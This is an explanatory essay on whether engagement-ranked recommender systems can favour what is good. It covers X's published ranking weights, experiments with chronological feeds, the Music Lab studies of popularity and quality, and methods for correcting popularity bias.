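# Can algorithms optimise for what is good when they measure only popularity and engagement?

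## What ranking algorithms measure and what "good" can mean

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person from a very large stock of posts, news stories, songs, films, products or job adverts. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Spotify, Netflix and Amazon all depend on such systems, and billions of people use them. The system's ranking algorithm scores the available items for a user and puts them in order. Because people have limited attention, this order largely determines what they see.

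Ranking algorithms work mostly from records of what people clicked, watched, liked or answered. Engineers, social scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a system built on such records can favour what is good, and about what "good" would have to mean for the question to be answerable.

The earliest systems asked people for ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, which came out of a September 2020 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, traces the history back to GroupLens. In the mid-1990s GroupLens asked readers of the Usenet discussion forums to rate posts with a single keystroke, and then predicted which other posts each reader would rate highly. Netflix began similarly, with star ratings. But most people would not rate every post they read or film they watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases instead. By the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on each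 reader's click history.

### From a stock of items to a feed

Most commercial systems share a basic design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024). Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model predicts how this user would respond to each candidate. The system combines the predictions for each item into a ranking score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Many systems then compare the items with each other so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen.

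X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published large parts of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a post through the 2025 release. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't, and drops any older than 48 hours. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the chance that the user will like it or reply to it, and a weighted sum of these gives the basic score. Further filters can remove spam or gore, and the system then mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and other material. The release doesn't include the weights X uses. The code contains 30 weights, all zero by default, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so outsiders can learn which reactions the system predicts but not how much each one counts towards a post's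 score.

In documentation updated in May 2026, X (2026) lists the reactions that a later version of its ranking algorithm predicts. They include likes, replies, reposts, clicks, time spent on a post and following its author, as well as negative reactions such as muting, blocking and reporting, which lower the score. Every prediction on the list is about what a person might do in response to a post, not whether the post is true or whether reading it will do them any good, although separate classifiers look for spam and rule violations.

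A program can predict whether a user will like a post because people resemble each other. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, compares the reasoning to an actuary's. If users with a certain history have engaged with a certain type of post, another user with that history probably will too. The categories need not be ones people would recognise. A recent purchase of a novelty sweater may predict engagement better than age or gender.

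Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting a reaction from deciding how much it should count. The platform can check its prediction of a like by waiting to see whether the user likes the post. How much a reply should count compared with a like is a judgment the platform makes, and better predictions do not improve that judgment.

### Engagement, popularity and retention

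Engagement here means an action a user takes on an item: a click, a like, a reply, a share, or time spent watching. Popularity is the total engagement an item has received from everyone. A song with a hundred million plays is popular, but its predicted engagement may be close to zero for a listener who skips everything in its genre. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) places real systems on a spectrum from simple popularity charts to fully personal predictions, with many in between that use patterns across users.

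Retention is how often users choose to come back to a platform as a whole over weeks or months, whereas engagement is measured on single items. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, points out that "the platform maximises X" can mean several things. X might be a goal for the whole company, such as the number of daily users, or what a team tries to raise over six to twelve months. It might also be the figure that decides whether a new feature launches after a week or two of testing, or a term in the ranking score. A company can therefore aim at retention while its ranking score consists largely of predicted clicks and likes, and people who argue about what it "optimises" may have different meanings in mind.

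The target is whatever the designer wants more of, such as user benefit, accuracy or civic value. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the target. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that is "thought to correlate with value" to somebody, which allows for engagement and value to differ. For example, according to Partnership on AI, early news recommenders took a click on a headline as the sign that a story was valuable to the reader, but clickbait attracts clicks to stories that readers don't find valuable.

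### Four senses of "good"

We can't judge how close a proxy comes to its target without defining the target. In arguments about feeds, "good" has at least four meanings, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

In one sense, a feed is good if its user would endorse it on reflection. People often want things that they wish they did not want. Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are spontaneous, and second-order desires, which concern what a person wants to want. Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of a guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone enjoys while wishing they didn't.

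What benefits the user is a different matter, since people can be wrong about what is good for them even after careful thought. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) defines well-being as the degree to which a system supports psychological, emotional and social health, and separates this from engagement or consumption. That definition is still loose, and Stray and colleagues concede that there is little consensus on how to define well-being. Researchers who defend recommender systems tend to skip this difficulty, usually by saying that the systems estimate people's preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders doesn't coherently explain how choice, preference and welfare relate. If they are right, it takes one argument to show that a user wanted what she clicked on, and another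 to show that it was good for her.

Good can also mean meeting the standards of a practice. A news report can be accurate and carefully sourced, or a recording well made, even if hardly anyone reads or plays it. The natural judges of this are people who know the craft. The Swedish public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan, and its recommender can use the ratings. But practitioners do not always agree. One journalist on a panel of the News Quality Initiative, which tries to define goals for news selection, said the platforms had simply inherited the profession's own confusion about principles and standards.

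Finally, an item can be good for society, including people who never open the app. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that recommendations add up across a population and may shift a whole culture. It proposes that designers draw on the principles of public service media as well as on individual interests. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO already polls thousands of viewers a day about the public value of what they have watched and gives the answers a weight in its recommender, according to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025). Meese and Herbertson's own survey design, for Australian news, asks about personal interest and public interest separately. They expect some respondents to rate a story as important to society but unengaging to themselves.

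Stray and colleagues describe a case in which these meanings of "good" conflict. A platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder. Research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for people in her position, but she has said that she wants to see them. If she would still say so after calm reflection, showing her the videos respects what she endorses but harms her. The videos may also be accurate and well made, so that an expert judging them by the standards of nutrition or film-making would find no fault. And to protect her, the platform must guess at an illness from her behaviour, which a society that cares about privacy has reason to dislike. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to override her stated wish. They leave the question open, and it is hard to see how better prediction could settle it.

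### Measurement and disagreement

The question of whether algorithms can optimise for what is good therefore has two parts: whether the target can be measured, and whose target it is.

The measurement problem arises even with one user who knows what she wants. Brown imagines a person who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds, and lists six possible explanations. Among them, the viewer may enjoy such videos and want more, may think them a waste of time even though this one caught her eye, may have hated it, or may not have been watching because her spouse had started talking. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Such errors may not cancel out across users. Stray and colleagues note that if older people read more slowly, a system that uses reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

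Even if a platform knew each person's considered view of every post, it would still have to decide what to do when those views conflict. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, hold that there is no single definition of value for a recommender to follow, because of philosophical difficulty, political pluralism and the dependence of value on context. They also say that many values are widely shared. It also matters who defines value. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) warns that conventional design risks imposing an organisation's vision of social good on people who do not hold its values. This could easily happen even with the best intentions. When Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values, almost everyone at the workshop they consulted was based in the United States. They anticipated this bias and added material from elsewhere, including African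 philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people.

The two problems overlap in practice, because whoever turns "safety" or "quality" into a number has to choose one meaning over others, and that choice can look like a technical detail. They still need different remedies. More data or a better survey may help with measurement, but neither will reconcile two communities that the platform already knows want opposite things.

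### Four posts

An invented example illustrates the difference. A platform has two communities, A with 60% of users and B with 40%, and four posts are candidates for the feed.

| Post (invented) | Predicted chance of a like | Predicted chance of a reply | Share of A who think it belongs in the feed | Share of B who think it belongs in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attack on B's politicians | 0.10 | 0.06 | 95% | 20% |
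| 2. A guide to flood-repair grants | 0.06 | 0.01 | 62% | 60% |
| 3. A celebrity quarrel | 0.12 | 0.03 | 30% | 30% |
| 4. A defence of a tradition dear to B | 0.07 | 0.02 | 15% | 90% |

A chance of 0.10 means that about ten of every hundred users who see the post will like it. A real system would make a separate prediction for each user, but the table uses one figure per post to keep the arithmetic short. The last two columns show what a perfect survey of each community would find. No real platform has such a survey for every post.

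The celebrity quarrel illustrates the measurement problem. In each community, 30% think it belongs in the feed, but its likes don't show this. For the attack on B's politicians and the defence of B's tradition, the survey has already measured what people think belongs in the feed, and the communities still disagree widely. Even a perfect survey of this kind would not record people's reasons, however. A member of B who wants the defence of the tradition in the feed may think it is well argued or good for the country, or may simply be glad to have read it.

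## How engagement becomes a ranking, and the case for it

A platform that knows only the first two columns of that table, the chances of a like and of a reply, still has to turn them into a single order. Most platforms do this with a weighted sum. For each type of action, the ranking algorithm multiplies the predicted probability that the user will take it by a weight, and then adds up the results:

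score(user, post) = Σ w(a) × P(a | user, post)

The sum runs over the action types a. P(a | user, post) is the predicted probability that this user will take action a on this post, such as liking it, and w(a) is the weight given to that action. The probabilities vary by user and post, but the weights are largely the same for everyone.

If a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10, the attack on B's politicians scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.70. The table gives the other scores and shows what happens if the designer ignores replies.

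| Post (invented) | Score with like 1, reply 10 | Score with like 1, reply 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An attack on B's politicians | 0.70 (first) | 0.10 (second) |
| 2. A guide to flood-repair grants | 0.16 (fourth) | 0.06 (fourth) |
| 3. A celebrity quarrel | 0.42 (second) | 0.12 (first) |
| 4. A defence of a tradition dear to B | 0.27 (third) | 0.07 (third) |

Both columns have the same users, posts and predictions, but a different post comes first in each. The attack comes first whenever a reply counts for more than two-thirds of a like, so it would also come first if the designer weighted replies and likes equally. Whether a post that starts arguments should rank above one that amuses people depends on what the feed is for. The designer decides this by choosing the weights, even if nobody at the company discussed it in those terms.

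The flood guide comes last either way, and would under any pair of positive weights, because it has the lowest chance of a like and the lowest chance of a reply. Yet most people in both communities think it belongs in the feed. To raise it, the platform would have to predict something other than likes and replies.

### Where the predictions and the weights come from

Platforms train their prediction models on their own records, in which each post that someone saw is an example labelled by whether they liked it. Meta says its models for Facebook's feed use signals such as how often the user interacts with the author, how long the user tends to look at photos, and even the phone's battery level. They also use the number of likes and comments a post already has, so popularity feeds into personal predictions. Facebook uses more than 100 prediction models. Most predict what the user will do, but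 some predict later effects, such as how many extra comments a post will attract if this user comments on it.

There is no comparable record of the right weights. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms often want the weights that would maximise long-term retention, but there is no consensus on how to find them. An experiment has to test each set of weights on a large group of users for a long time, so a company can try only a few combinations. Existing data are more plentiful but can mislead, because people who write long comments differ in many ways from people who don't.

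*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of optimising for return visits, which are sparse, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation. The researchers tried to predict which light users of a platform would go on to use it more, based on a single day's behaviour. Given one person who did and one who did not, their model would pick the right one 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Several shallow signals of engagement switched from positive to negative, or the reverse, once the researchers allowed for how many items people had seen, but saving an item stayed positive. Without this correction, a team could easily give some actions a weight with the wrong sign.

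Netflix builds a similar estimate into the training of its model. In *GenRec* (2026), an engagement counts for more if it resembles those that have tended to precede good long-term outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. This makes the weights less arbitrary, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are good. *DCEO* (2026), which covers search on a shopping site, shows how much the weights can depend on that decision. Its software learns the weights itself. It put 99.9% of the weight on the predicted chance of a click when the objective was the number of clicks over four days, 53% when the objective was purchases, and 40% when it was the total value of sales.

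### The weights X has published

Twitter published its weights in spring 2023, along with much of its code. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls this the first time a major social media platform had released such a formula. Twitter changed the weights often and kept them in a file separate from the code. An early commentary, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, gives a reply the value of 27 reposts, while the April 2023 table reproduced by the software vendor PostEverywhere gives it the value of 13.5. Twitter had already revised the file once by the time Narayanan wrote, which may explain the difference.

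X left the real weights out of its 2025 release but published them on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the 2026 release, gives the main values.

| Predicted action | Weight, April 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | – |
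| Copying the link | – | 20 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

A reply thus went from 27 times the weight of a like to ten times, the ratio in the invented example.

These weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. X's developers added a note explaining this the day after the release, because many people had misread the numbers and a claim had spread that a single report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to have any effect.

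With X's weights of 0.5 and 5, the attack scores highest of the four posts at 0.35, followed by the quarrel at 0.21, the defence of the tradition at 0.135 and the guide at 0.08. Assuming that nobody would report the other three, if a viewer has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting the attack, its score falls by about 0.02 and it stays first. If the chance is one in 1,000, its score falls by 0.234 and it drops to third. So the same post might come first in the feed of a typical member of A and much lower in the feed of somebody in B who tends to report such posts.

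Even small weights can matter. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which examines the August code, reports a weight of 0.004 for each second the user is expected to spend on a post. If taken at face value, ten seconds of expected viewing adds 0.04 to the score, almost as much as a 10% chance of a like. Narayanan had welcomed that the 2023 formula apparently left out viewing time, because people find it hard not to stare at trashy posts that they would never share.

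The code also shows that X recently changed how it weights replies. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has said that the reply prediction was the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. He was responding to a study showing that replies often go to posts that clash with users' stated values. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier describes the remedy as a "15x boost" to the reply prediction for friends' posts, and says that it cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost in the published code is smaller. JOPR found that when the viewer and the poster follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts, which makes it four times as large. Bier gave no data for the drop in ragebait, so it is hard to know how much the change achieved. But X evidently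 decided that an angry reply to a stranger was worth less than a reply to a friend, and changed the weight to reflect this.

X adjusts the weighted sums before it sets the final order. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, and raises the scores of some posts by little-known authors. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X's public release of its algorithm omits the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

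### Four things a platform can maximise

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective: company goals, team goals, launch tests and, at the lowest level, ranking weights. Teams check their longer-term goals by withholding their new features from a group of users and comparing that group with everyone who has the features.

A change can look bad on one measure and good on another. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by a combination of clicks and watch time instead of expected clicks alone. Clicks fell in the short term, and a team that judged launches only by clicks would have dropped the change. But YouTube reported that retention rose in the long run.

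### The case for ranking by engagement

One reason to use engagement is that there is so much of it. Facebook ranks posts for more than two billion people, most of whom won't fill in a form about what they have just read. It can record their clicks and replies without asking them anything, in every language and on posts that are only minutes old. No panel of editors could keep up. Engagement also changes as people's interests change, so someone who takes up gardening doesn't have to tell the platform.

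Ranking by engagement also means that the designer does not have to judge people's tastes. Economists use the term revealed preference for what they infer a person wants from what that person does. The argument is that a user could have scrolled past the celebrity quarrel or closed the app, but stopped to read it. She knows her own interests better than an engineer does, so her choice to stop is good evidence that she wanted to read it. If the platform shows her less gossip because gossip is low in quality, it replaces her idea of quality with somebody else's. Her behaviour also takes time and effort, whereas telling a survey that she likes serious journalism takes very little of either.

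The argument is serious, especially for a company whose users have very different ideas of a good life. But the designer does not avoid making judgments as completely as the argument implies, since someone has to decide how much weight to give a reply.

Defenders can accept that some clicks are mistakes and say that the mistakes show up later. A misleading headline attracts clicks, but readers who keep being disappointed will visit less, and a platform that wants to retain them will then give clicks less weight. Staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report on thought that long comments were a better sign than short ones that people would stay, and that bookmarking an item or following its author was a better sign than passive viewing. On this view, a platform that weights these actions well can use engagement to predict what will keep people coming back.

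Concluding that users benefit requires a further assumption. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, makes it briefly, stating that higher retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare". The study's model estimates what people choose to watch, so it does not test this assumption. The assumption is perhaps most plausible for a service like Netflix, where subscribers have to keep paying and a decision to renew is usually more deliberate than a click.

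### Comparisons with chronological feeds

If engagement predictions help people find what they want, people should use a platform less when they get the newest posts first instead. Several platforms have tested this, some of them for years, and it is what they found. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results:

| Platform and date | Effect of a chronological or partly chronological feed |
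|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after ten days, and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, group set up in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts viewed per day |

These figures measure time spent and posts viewed. The evidence on retention comes mainly from platform staff, who told the workshop that users with chronological feeds also came back less in their internal experiments.

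The chronological feeds also contained more low-quality content than the ranked ones. In the 2020 experiments, they raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in the chronological feed.

The experiments, though, compared chronological feeds with each platform's full production ranking, which contained many terms besides engagement predictions, including measures of quality. They therefore don't show that the engagement predictions kept untrustworthy content out. Meta, for instance, says that Facebook also predicts whether a post is problematic and moves such posts down. A user who switches to a chronological feed may lose much of this demotion along with the engagement predictions, and losing the demotion could account for the entire rise in untrustworthy content.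 Engagement predictions could even favour untrustworthy posts, with the quality terms more than offsetting the effect.

The same problem affects the results for time spent, although it seems less likely to change their direction. The chronological feeds also weren't purely chronological, since most kept some quality filters and rules to stop one source from dominating. And the experiments changed the feeds of only a few people. If a whole platform went chronological, people would presumably post differently, perhaps more often, to stay near the top. To isolate the effect of engagement, a platform would have to keep its filters and quality terms fixed and remove only the predictions of likes, replies and so on, which none of the public experiments did.

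Platforms' own rankings also don't necessarily hold people's attention as well as any ranking could. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to give some of its 9,386 participants one of five alternative rankings for six months. Taken together, the alternatives cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The effects are small and the experiment covered only desktop use, but at least for these users, X's own ranking did not maximise active time.

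### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most of these experiments took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also gave it to people who had been using the chronological feed. They worked independently of X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the two feeds. The survey company YouGov recruited active US users, 76% of whom were on the algorithmic feed, the default. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

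Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised an index of how much they used X by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off lowered the index by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on well-being.

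Political opinions showed the same asymmetry. People who switched to the algorithm gave higher priority to issues that Republicans care about, by 0.11 standard deviations, and became more favourable to the Kremlin's side in the war in Ukraine, by 0.12. Their party loyalties and their dislike of the other side did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and that posts from followed accounts still appear in a chronological feed.

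The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also had 58% fewer posts by news organisations, 27% more by political activists and 21% more by entertainment accounts.

The results for switching on come from only about 1,200 people, who had all been using the chronological feed. They may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control, and this could account for some of the asymmetry. Like the earlier experiments, this one also compared two whole systems. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the code that Twitter released that March multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. If subscribers leaned right, that boost could have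 produced some of the conservative tilt independently of predicted likes and replies.

### What coming back can show

Retention is better evidence of benefit than clicks are, because people have had time to notice if they were disappointed. The evidence is stronger still when an experiment randomly assigns people to one of two rankings. People may return to a platform because their friends are there or because there is no good alternative, but this is equally true of both groups. If one group comes back more, the difference in ranking is the cause.

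The experiment does not show why the ranking had this effect. It might have made the feed more useful, or it might have strengthened a habit of checking it. A person who opens the app forty times a day and wishes she didn't still scores highly on this measure. Defenders can reply that many habits are good, like reading a newspaper at breakfast, and that people eventually drop those that make them miserable. Some people do, but gamblers can return for years to something they would prefer to do less, and leaving a social network also means leaving the people on it. In the X experiment, use went up and well-being did not detectably change. That is hard to reconcile with a large benefit, though seven weeks may be too short to see one.

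Time spent is even more ambiguous. A chronological feed runs out of new posts, so someone who spends 20% less time on it may have been bored, or may have read everything she came for.

Revealed preference is also harder to rely on here because people who joined the algorithmic feed followed accounts it had shown them, and those choices shaped what they saw next. If a ranking partly creates the preferences it later satisfies, a user's return shows that the feed suits her as she is now, but not that she is better off than she would have been with a different feed and different tastes.

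Retention also concerns only the person who returns. The attack on B's politicians might keep members of A coming back for months, and their visit count would be just as high if the attack made life worse for everybody in B.

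## How far popularity reveals quality

If many people have chosen something, that seems to be some evidence that it is good. A traveller in an unfamiliar city might pick a busy restaurant over an empty one for this reason. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* points out that following a crowd can be rational if the crowd knows more than the newcomer. Platforms do something similar when they publish charts and trending lists, or use the number of likes a post already has in their predictions. But if most of the diners chose the restaurant because it was busy, the full room reflects only a few people's opinions of the food.

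### Two equally good songs

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Two equally good songs start with one download each. Each new listener downloads one of them, and the chance that she picks a song equals its share of the downloads so far.

The first listener is equally likely to pick either song. If she picks song A, it then has two of the three downloads, so the second listener picks A with probability 2/3. The chance that both pick A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both pick B is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they pick different songs.

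After n listeners, song A is equally likely to have any number of downloads from 0 to n. Any particular sequence in which k listeners pick A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability that A has k downloads is 1/(n + 1) for every k. In the long run, then, A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half the time, one song ends up with over three-quarters of the downloads, although the two are equally good. If a thousand listeners had each tossed a coin instead, A's share would be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

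Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, and social scientists call the wider pattern cumulative advantage. Each song's share of downloads eventually settles, because one more download makes little difference once there are hundreds. Someone who saw a stable split of 80% to 20% would probably conclude that listeners preferred the leading song.

A difference in quality shows up in downloads only slowly. Suppose listeners find A 10% more attractive, so that each of its downloads counts as 1.1 when they choose. A will eventually take almost the whole market, but B will still be ahead about 35% of the time after a thousand downloads and about 22% of the time after a million.

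### The Music Lab experiments

Real markets have only one history, so nobody can rerun one to check whether a hit would be a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by building a music website with several histories. Its 14,341 participants, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers, could play any of 48 songs by unknown bands, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it for free.

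The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of the bands and songs. Each of the others went to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads. Since the songs were the same and the visitors were alike on average, the worlds could differ only through chance and visitors' influence on each other.

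They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, each world listed its songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

The experiment measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. It measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. A song with 5% of downloads in one world and 1% in another adds a difference of four percentage points for that pair. Some difference would arise by luck even without influence. Splitting the independent group into two random halves, a thousand times, and comparing the halves showed how much.

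In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition, and success was less predictable. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the order of the list reinforced the counts. (The second experiment also drew a different crowd, 74% female compared with 36% in the first, so the comparison between the two is less clean than the comparisons within each.)

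Songs that did well in the independent condition also tended to do well in the worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, and the rank of middling songs varied the most. So a chart may separate the very best songs from the very worst but be a poor guide to the order of those in between.

One reason may be that people heard so little of the music. According to the *Supporting Online Material* (2006) by Salganik and colleagues, the median participant played one of the 48 songs and downloaded none. When people try so few items, a small nudge towards one of them can make a big difference.

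Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then tested whether false popularity could become real. They inverted the true popularity of the songs, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular, and let 12,207 participants listen and download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also reduced downloads overall, which suggests that people found fewer songs they wanted to keep.

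*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number resist it and choose the better option. Their choices raise its count, which gives the next people a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead. It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it.

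### Popular taste and other standards

"Quality" in the Music Lab experiments meant popularity among people who chose independently. This is a reasonable measure of what these listeners liked. Listeners were also much more likely to download songs with higher star ratings after playing them, with a correlation of 0.87. But they picked what to play by name, so a good title may have helped a song count as one of the best. No musicians judged whether the songs were well made. The experiments show that popularity depends partly on chance, but they don't measure how far popular taste would differ from another standard of quality even without chance.

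Some evidence shows how closely popularity tracks quality, mostly for films and household products. *Popular Appeal versus Expert Judgments of Motion Pictures* found that ordinary viewers and professional critics emphasise different criteria. In *Taste versus the Market*, Holbrook and Addis (2007) report that earlier studies had found a significant but weak relationship between expert judgment and popular appeal. They separate how much viewers like a film from how many people go to see it, and warn that marketing had distorted the earlier results. A heavily advertised film can fill cinemas with people who turn out not to like it. When that happens, weak agreement between critics and the box office partly reflects advertising budgets rather than taste.

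Critics also influence what people watch, so even this weak relationship may overstate how far the two groups agree. In *The Influence of Expert Reviews on Consumer Demand for Experience Goods*, Reinstein and Snyder (2005) studied the American television critics Siskel and Ebert. A review published after a film's opening weekend can't have affected that weekend's takings, so if well-reviewed films in this group still open better, the cause must be something else, such as their quality. Any extra advantage for films that were well reviewed before they opened is a sign of the critics' influence. They found that this influence was smaller than the raw correlation suggests but still detectable, especially for dramas.

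Popular judgment can be tested more strictly on household products, because laboratories can measure how well they work. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared the average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products. Of any two products, the one with the higher user rating also did better in the tests only 57% of the time, according to CU Boulder (2016), where chance would give 50%. User ratings did not predict resale prices, and many averages were based on too few ratings to be informative.

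Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, reply that a low correlation between star ratings and laboratory tests is unsurprising, partly for statistical reasons. Buyers may also care about things the tests leave out, such as how a product looks. Star ratings differ from popularity, because each is a considered judgement by someone who has usually bought the product. But if these judgements match laboratory tests so poorly, sales figures alone are unlikely to do much better.

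All of these studies use experts or tests as the standard of quality. Whether critics deserve that role is a separate question, which David Hume discussed in the eighteenth century.

### When popularity is informative

Popularity can still help people find good things if enough of them judge quality for themselves. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a market of 1,000 items, each with a fixed quality between 0 and 1. At each step, a simulated user picks an item either by its quality or by its place in the popularity ranking. The items picked have an average quality of about 0.67 when users always go by quality, but only 0.5, no better than picking at random, when they always go by popularity.

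The results in between depend on how far down the ranking people look. If they explore widely, following popularity only adds noise to what they could find out themselves. If they look only at the top few items, whichever ones got lucky early on quickly become fixed there. Some copying helps in a narrow range between these two cases. When the second item in the ranking gets half as much attention as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on, average quality is highest if users choose by popularity about 30% of the time. The other 70% of choices are independent judgments, which other users can then draw on through the ranking.

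Real people often can't recognise quality directly, but these users do so whenever they ignore the ranking. Quality again means the chance that someone would choose an item without knowing its popularity. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) makes a weaker assumption, that users can pick out the best items only within a random subset. Its model also has a harmful regime and a benign one, and in the benign one a small effort by users is enough to align popularity with quality perfectly.

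A platform can also improve the count by dividing recommendations by the number of people who opened the story. Suppose 160 of the 400 people who opened one story recommended it, and 50 of the 100 who opened another did. The first has more recommendations, but the second has the higher rate, 50% compared with 40%, and may have fewer readers only because it was lower on the page.

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues tested ranking by this rate in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017). They showed ten science stories to 1,621 people, each of whom read one and could recommend it. They divided these people into 16 separate worlds of about 100, with four worlds for each way of presenting the stories.

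| Order of the stories | Earlier recommendations visible? | Average share of the top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommendations first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest recommendation rate first | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest recommendation rate first | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the researchers ranked stories by popularity, a different story won in each of the four worlds. Two of the winners had low recommendation rates, and each was the first story anyone had recommended in its world. When the researchers ranked stories by recommendation rate and still showed the earlier recommendations, two stories with similarly high rates won two worlds each, and outcomes were significantly more predictable than under the popularity ranking.

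Dividing a story's recommendations by its number of readers removes much of the distortion, because chance mostly affects which stories people read. The story at the top got about 30% of clicks even when the order was random, and around 40% when people could see earlier recommendations. But once people had read a story, neither its position nor its popularity detectably affected whether they recommended it.

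Abeliuk and colleagues could judge quality more easily than a real platform could, because they estimated each story's rate from all 16 worlds together, and a platform has only one. A new item also has no rate until some people have seen it, so a platform has to show it before knowing whether it is any good. In the simulations in *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers*, slightly more visibility for little-known creators gave most of the better ones a greater chance of success in line with their quality, and left the worst slightly worse off. X raises the scores of some posts by little-known authors, which could have a similar effect.

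Even a perfect correction reveals only how often people respond to an item once they see it. In the invented example of four posts, the flood-repair guide had the lowest chance of a like per viewer, so it would still rank last.

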